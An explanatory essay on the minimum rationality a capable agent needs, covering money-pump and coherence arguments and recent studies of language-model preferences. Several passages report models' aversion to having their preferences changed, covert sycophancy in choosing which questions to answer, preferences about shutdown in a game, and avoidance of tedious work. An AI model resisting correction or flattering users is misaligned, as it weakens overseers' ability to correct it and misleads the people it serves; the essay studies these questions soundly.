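Mathematics suits this approach because people can check proofs, and computers can check those written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of them. The model fully solved about 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. The release included a complete Lean proof for 42%.

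Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. The many attempts were therefore mostly at different problems. OpenAI published no results for more than nine in ten of the problems, but those failures did little harm, and the successes included some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

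The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fourteen other proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in advanced mathematics. Without a formal proof, checking requires scarce expertise, as OpenAI had acknowledged about an earlier set of research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Even with a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean checks only the proof.

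Failing to solve a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades isn't irrational, so the release provides little evidence about how irrational the model is. It is relevant because an agent can do extremely valuable work with a low success rate when failures do little harm and are easy to recognise. This doesn't apply to surgeons or pilots, who can't discard 90% of their attempts.

### A mind made of stored answers

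If memory were unlimited, an agent might not need to reason at all. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. He described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence because it only looks up its answers.

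Legg and Hutter would disagree, because they judge an agent only by its results. The machine matters for a lower bound on rationality whichever view is right. It draws no conclusions, weighs no evidence and learns nothing while it runs, yet it succeeds at every conversation it covers, and its avoidable loss could be zero. So if the bound is about how an agent reasons, and memory is unlimited, no finite set of tasks requires a minimum level of rationality.

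Nobody could build the machine, because its table would be too large. If a person could say any of 1,000 things at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns could go in 10⁶⁰ ways, while the earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any agent of realistic size has to use the same knowledge in many situations, which is a good practical reason to expect general problem-solvers to reason in some way. Filling in the table would also take a great deal of intelligence, because someone would have to choose a sensible reply to every possible remark.

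The world-model theorems apply to stored answers too, because they depend only on what an agent does. If a table listed which way a robot should turn for every value of r, anyone could use it to work out how often the door opens. An agent can therefore act from a table without reasoning, but the table must still contain accurate information about the world.

### What human success shows

People are the best evidence that a general problem-solver can be quite irrational. They neglect base rates, anchor on irrelevant numbers and favour their own side, yet they have built cities, eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon. So the least rationality needed to do such things, in circumstances like theirs, can't be more than people have.

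This gives us an upper bound on the minimum but no lower bound. If a student passes an exam with 62 marks, the pass mark is 62 or lower. It could be 60 or 20, and we would need the results of students who failed to rule out the lower values. We have no comparable results for technological civilization. Other animals have not built one, but they differ from people in language, hands and social life as well as in rationality, so we can't tell which difference stopped them.

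The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled the niche because we got there first. This makes sense if evolution raised intelligence gradually and a civilization began as soon as some species was clever enough, because that species would then be only just clever enough.

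The argument is weaker if civilization also depended on something other than intelligence. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. They may have needed a stable climate, larger populations or a long accumulation of knowledge, in which case their intelligence could have been well above the minimum all that time. A less intelligent species might also have built a civilization if it cooperated better or lived longer. Even if Bostrom is right about intelligence, the same may not be true of rationality, because people with the same reasoning ability can differ a good deal in how well they use it. A species might be near the minimum for intelligence and far above the minimum for rationality, or the reverse.

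The ceiling applies only to agents that resemble people in the relevant ways. An AI might have the same total avoidable loss as a person but concentrate it in a few enormous mistakes. This matters because one terrible decision can bankrupt a company that has survived a thousand slightly bad ones.

### Why the minimum moves

An agent can be rational enough to solve problems in one environment but not in another. In the 1,000-step task, an agent that is right 99% of the time almost never finishes if one mistake is fatal. If it notices each mistake at once and can try the step again, it finishes every time and needs only about 1,010 attempts in all. Its judgement is the same in both cases, except that in the second it can see when a step has failed. A hostile environment makes an agent more likely to fail, as it did with KataGo.

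Some environments are also harder to learn about. Richens and colleagues infer from their theorem that no agent can reliably do long tasks well in a domain if it can't feasibly learn how that domain works. More rationality wouldn't remove that obstacle, though an agent that recognised it might avoid long plans and check its situation more often.

Greater resources can lower the minimum rationality an agent needs. With more computing power, it can make more attempts or collect more votes, and with more memory it can replace some of its reasoning with stored answers. Extra time lets it recover from a poor starting opinion. None of this helps much against a mistake that the agent repeats in every attempt, so extra resources compensate for random errors better than for bias.

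Outside help may matter most. Few people could work out for themselves which mushrooms are poisonous, when to plant wheat or how to treat an infection. They rely on books, teachers and colleagues, and on courts and accountants to catch some of their errors. A person who lost all of this would have the same biases but could solve far fewer problems. Language models also depend on help, including prompts, test programs, proof checkers and the people who read their work.

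Anyone who states a minimum therefore has to say how much help counts as part of the agent. GPT-4.1-mini made more than a million correct moves inside a system that gave it a strategy, split up the task and counted its votes. Working alone, with one mistake in every thousand moves, it would have had less than a one in 10⁴⁰⁰ chance of finishing the same puzzle.

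## Whether capable AI would be pushed towards rationality

A capable agent can be quite irrational, but it might not stay that way for long. Its mistakes waste things it wants, which gives it a reason to correct them.

### The argument from waste

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that self-improving AI systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) claims that self-improvement makes systems converge on one design, which comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. An agent of this design maximises expected utility. It gives each outcome a utility, multiplies that by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

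1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility wastes resources.
2. A capable self-improving agent can find the flaws that cause the waste and remove them.
3. It will want to remove them, because the wasted resources could have served its goals.
4. It will continue until there are no such flaws left.
5. A capable self-improving agent will therefore end up maximising expected utility, or nearly so.

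Cyclic preferences are the clearest example of the waste. Suppose an agent owns painting A and has $100. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. A dealer who owns B and C can then make these trades:

| Swap | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $99 |
| 2 | C | B | $98 |
| 3 | B | A | $97 |

The agent has its original painting back and is $3 poorer. After 99 swaps it will have A and $1. An agent that ranked A above B and B above C would pay for at most two swaps, from C to B and from B to A.

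Philosophers call this a money pump, and it exploits inconsistent preferences much as a Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the agent pays only for the last swap but still ends up worse off.

### What the theorems prove

Avoiding cycles is only part of maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility when its preferences meet four conditions:

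- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will accept a small enough risk of C for the chance to get A instead of B.

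Their theorem isn't about waste, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that writers on AI safety often overlook this. They cite such theorems as proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some way and better in none. Thornley argues that no theorem proves this.

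Completeness illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an agent has a good seat on a flight to Paris and can't rank Rome against Paris, whether the Paris seat is good or bad. It might swap its ticket for one to Rome, then swap that for a bad seat to Paris, and end up worse off. It can prevent this by never taking an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Having given up the good seat to Paris, it would refuse the bad one. The agent then avoids the loss, even though its preferences are still incomplete and it therefore doesn't maximise expected utility.

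One reply to Thornley's post objects that its definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. On a looser definition, such a theorem shows only that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating behaviour is consistent in a certain way. Such theorems exist, but they don't establish the first premise. Another commenter thinks Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness. This reply is more serious, because *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to have compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence. Gustafsson rejects the idea that an agent can rationally escape them by sticking to a plan or rule. But even if following the rule about rejected options were irrational in some sense, an AI that followed it would lose nothing in the Paris case. So Thornley seems right that the threat of loss doesn't force an agent to have complete preferences.

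Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay $1 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of some catastrophe, and also $1 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. This seems excessive, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, so the loss is not guaranteed.

### Planning ahead

A common objection, which Dougherty describes in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, is that an agent with cyclic preferences may foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade. Suppose the owner of painting A knows about all three swaps, and knows that the dealer will leave if the owner refuses one. If the owner accepts the second swap, it will also accept the third and end up with A and $97. If it refuses the second, it keeps C and $99. It prefers C and $99, so it stops after the first swap.

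Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* shows that a persistent dealer can still exploit an agent that plans ahead. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, need weaker assumptions about how the agent reasons. A pump of this kind uses three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealing:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
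3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

If the agent reaches the third offer, it will accept, because it prefers C to A. At the second offer, it is therefore in effect choosing between B and C, so it takes B. At the first offer, it is choosing between A with $99 and B with $100. It prefers A by more than a dollar, so it pays to keep a painting it already owned. It could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing all three offers.

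An agent that decided at the start to refuse everything, and kept to that decision, would lose nothing. Rabinowicz agrees that such a resolute agent can't be exploited. But to carry out its plan, it has to turn down C at the end even though it prefers C to A. So the threat of exploitation may change how an agent acts without making its preferences consistent.

### Flaws that nobody exploits

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects three claims that would together let us predict how advanced AI will behave. Harris's *Summary* of the paper lists them: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do.

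Against the first claim, Bales points out that successful institutions can have cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors vote on where to open an office:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Leeds | York | Hull |
| Bob | York | Hull | Leeds |
| Carol | Hull | Leeds | York |

Each director has a consistent ranking, but the board prefers Leeds to York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, by two votes to one each time. Companies face strong competition, yet many still decide by majority vote. Either such cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

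To exploit a cycle in an agent's preferences, someone has to know about it, want to profit from it, and control the things the agent wants to swap. A swindler usually has easier methods, such as lying or knowing more about the goods, and these work just as well on an agent with consistent preferences. Removing the cycle also takes effort that could go into making the agent better at spotting lies.

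This is a good objection when exploitation is rare and the agent makes few deals. Suppose a flaw loses $100 in one deal out of every million. Its average cost is a hundredth of a cent per deal, so a $1,000 repair pays for itself only after ten million deals. A person will never make that many, but a widely used AI system might make them quickly. Its users may also search for flaws, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others. KataGo's weakness hardly mattered for years, until an opponent learned to exploit it in nearly every game.

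Bales objects to the third claim on the grounds that any behaviour is rational for some goal, as Mindermann and Armstrong's proof also shows. For example, the agent that paid $3 to get its painting back may have wanted to own all three paintings in turn. Predicting that an AI will maximise expected utility is therefore uninformative unless we know something about its goals.

### Would an agent correct itself?

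An agent might correct its flaws even if nobody exploited them. Suppose an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, with each version making whatever changes it considers improvements. If this process ends, it ends at a fixed point, a version that would make no further changes. According to the argument, an irrational agent will see its irrationality as a defect and remove it, while a rational agent has no such reason to change, so the fixed points will be rational agents.

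The argument works well for some flaws. Suppose an agent divides the value of any delayed sum by 1 + 0.2d, where d is the delay in days. It prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because it values the $110 at only about $92. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, which it values at $15.28, to $100 in 30 days, which it values at $14.29. It can predict that once the 30 days have passed it will switch to taking the $100, which it now considers a mistake. If it could rewrite itself, it would make its future self wait. It would still take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, though, because it approves of that choice now.

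This pattern, hyperbolic discounting, is common in people. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found it in language models by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and the fit improved as models became more capable. Greater ability alone did not remove the inconsistency, though the models may have been reproducing human answers to such questions, and they had no opportunity to rewrite themselves.

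Other flaws can survive because they affect the agent's judgement of what counts as a flaw. The equal-sequence agent, which gives the next flip a 1/2 probability of heads even after 1,000 heads in a row, is an example. Suppose it considers adopting Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of 0.999. By its own beliefs, its present method has an expected squared error of 0.25, and Laplace's rule has one of:

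$$(0.999-0.5)^2+0.25\approx 0.50$$

The agent therefore concludes that the better method would double its error, and keeps the one it has. Further losses won't change its mind, because it learns nothing from the flips. The AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior is similarly stuck, because it expects to get zero reward forever if it changes its behaviour.

An agent may also have trouble repairing a flaw it can see. The owner of the paintings has to reverse one of its three preferences to break its cycle. Suppose it reverses its preference for C over A. The new version will pay to exchange C for A, which the present version regards as paying to be worse off. The same problem arises whichever preference it reverses, so it may decide to leave all three alone.

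An AI's aversion to being changed can keep its other flaws in place, and the aversion itself can be stable. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate possible futures in which their own preferences had reversed. More capable models rated large reversals less favourably. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Objecting to new goals can be rational, since an agent with different goals will probably do less for its present ones. But the same aversion would preserve a mistake that the agent took to be one of its goals.

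A defender of the argument could reply that stubbornly irrational agents are rare among all possible minds. Even if they are, whether a particular system becomes rational depends on where it starts. An agent that starts with the equal-sequence prior will keep it, however many other priors would have let it learn.

Research on people gives some reason to doubt that ability leads to self-correction. Emily Pronin and her colleagues reported in 2002 that people think they are less prone to common biases than others are, a tendency they called the bias blind spot. Stanovich, West and Russell Meserve found in 2012 that people with greater cognitive ability had this blind spot at least as strongly as others. People also differ in how much they want to improve. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI prediction case study 5* notes that Omohundro counts people who want to improve themselves as evidence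 for his view, and argues that people who don't should count against it. The comparison with people is limited because they can't inspect or rewrite their own brains, while a machine might be able to do both.

But current models don't describe their own decisions well. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. They worked out which weighting of missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals best explained each model's choices, given its stated probabilities, and also asked each model what weighting it was using.

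| Model | Choices that fit the inferred costs | Choices that fit the costs the model reported for the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the team chose them to fit the decisions. Even so, GPT-5's own account of its goals would be a poor guide for a system deciding what to correct.

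Even an agent that successfully corrected itself would probably keep any bias that would take more time to remove than the extra accuracy was worth, like the one that remained after four steps in the anchoring example.

### What training rewards

Developers also remove flaws, and they have a commercial reason to do so. Which flaws they remove depends on what they can measure. When a proof checker or an automatic test can judge the answers, a flaw that causes wrong answers lowers the model's reward, so training tends to remove it, at least for the kinds of problem included in training. If people rate the answers instead, a flaw lowers the reward only when the raters notice and dislike it, so sycophancy can survive.

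In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks 20 models choose when given options. In one experiment, each model saw two questions, picked one and answered it. The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that, between two otherwise similar questions, a model would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and suggest that training on human approval may have caused it, but they could not test this because they had no versions of the models from before fine-tuning.

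In another experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They preferred the short version more strongly for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Disliking tedious work isn't irrational, but customers often want AI to do such work, so commercial pressure evidently hasn't removed every tendency they would object to.

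Developers can also train for consistency directly, as Yamin and colleagues did with small models, but the improvement carried over only partly to new subjects and wordings.

### Do preferences become more consistent?

If capable systems come under pressure to be consistent, more capable models should have fewer cycles in their preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling. They had the models repeatedly choose between two outcomes, then looked for cycles among sets of three. The largest models had cycles in less than 1% of these sets, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random.

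Larger models also came closer to maximising expected utility when the options were gambles. When they answered free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Their consistency did not guarantee good values. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

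Mazeika and colleagues put each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. This is a sensible way to find out what a model prefers, but it hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always picks the first option will seem indifferent. Wang and colleagues instead counted cycles in the models' actual choices. When models chose between questions, the more capable ones tended to have fewer cycles. The correlation was −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured one position. When models chose between work tasks from different industries, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which could be chance. Part of the trend may therefore come from weak models that choose by position. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models included, since choosing by position is inconsistent too.

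In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether a model has a single ranking of its options. Studies like Mazeika and colleagues' treat a model's inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. If so, a model that picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than noise could explain. One model, gpt-oss-20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

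They propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. The company board shows how this could produce cycles. If a model picked Alice's, Bob's or Carol's ranking at random for each choice, it would choose Leeds over York, York over Hull, and Hull over Leeds, each two-thirds of the time. The number of rankings needed to explain a model's choices varied widely. On moral dilemmas, it was nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and only one for Gemma 4 31B, though it was about three for Gemma on jokes.

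These results don't directly contradict the finding that cycles are rare in the largest models. Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models, and their test detects milder inconsistencies than cycles. Two jokes are also harder to rank than a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

A model can also rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of what a user wanted and asked how much the user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model's answers are $300 for one flight and $380 for another, and both cost $250, it should also estimate that the second could cost $80 more before the user became indifferent between them. When Ford and colleagues asked such questions directly, they found large and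 persistent disagreements with the prices the models had given separately. The test measures the models' judgements about a user's preferences, not their own preferences, but an AI that shops for someone has to make these judgements.

Models may also fail to weigh some outcomes against each other. In *Beyond Mimicry* by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), eight models played a game in which the highest-scoring move could bring a consequence such as shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, a lower-scoring move brought free time. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. But a model that always goes for points isn't necessarily inconsistent, because it may not care about being shut down or may not believe the game will lead to it.

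In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences of this kind influence a model's other behaviour. They first confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences. A single ranking for each model and subject correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

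Judges who didn't know which outcome the prompt had promised preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the models to do well improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so they had been capable of doing better. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But if a model's rankings don't affect how hard it works, they may not give it a reason to correct its own flaws either. The argument from waste applies to agents that act to get what they want, and consistent answers don't show that a model is such an agent.
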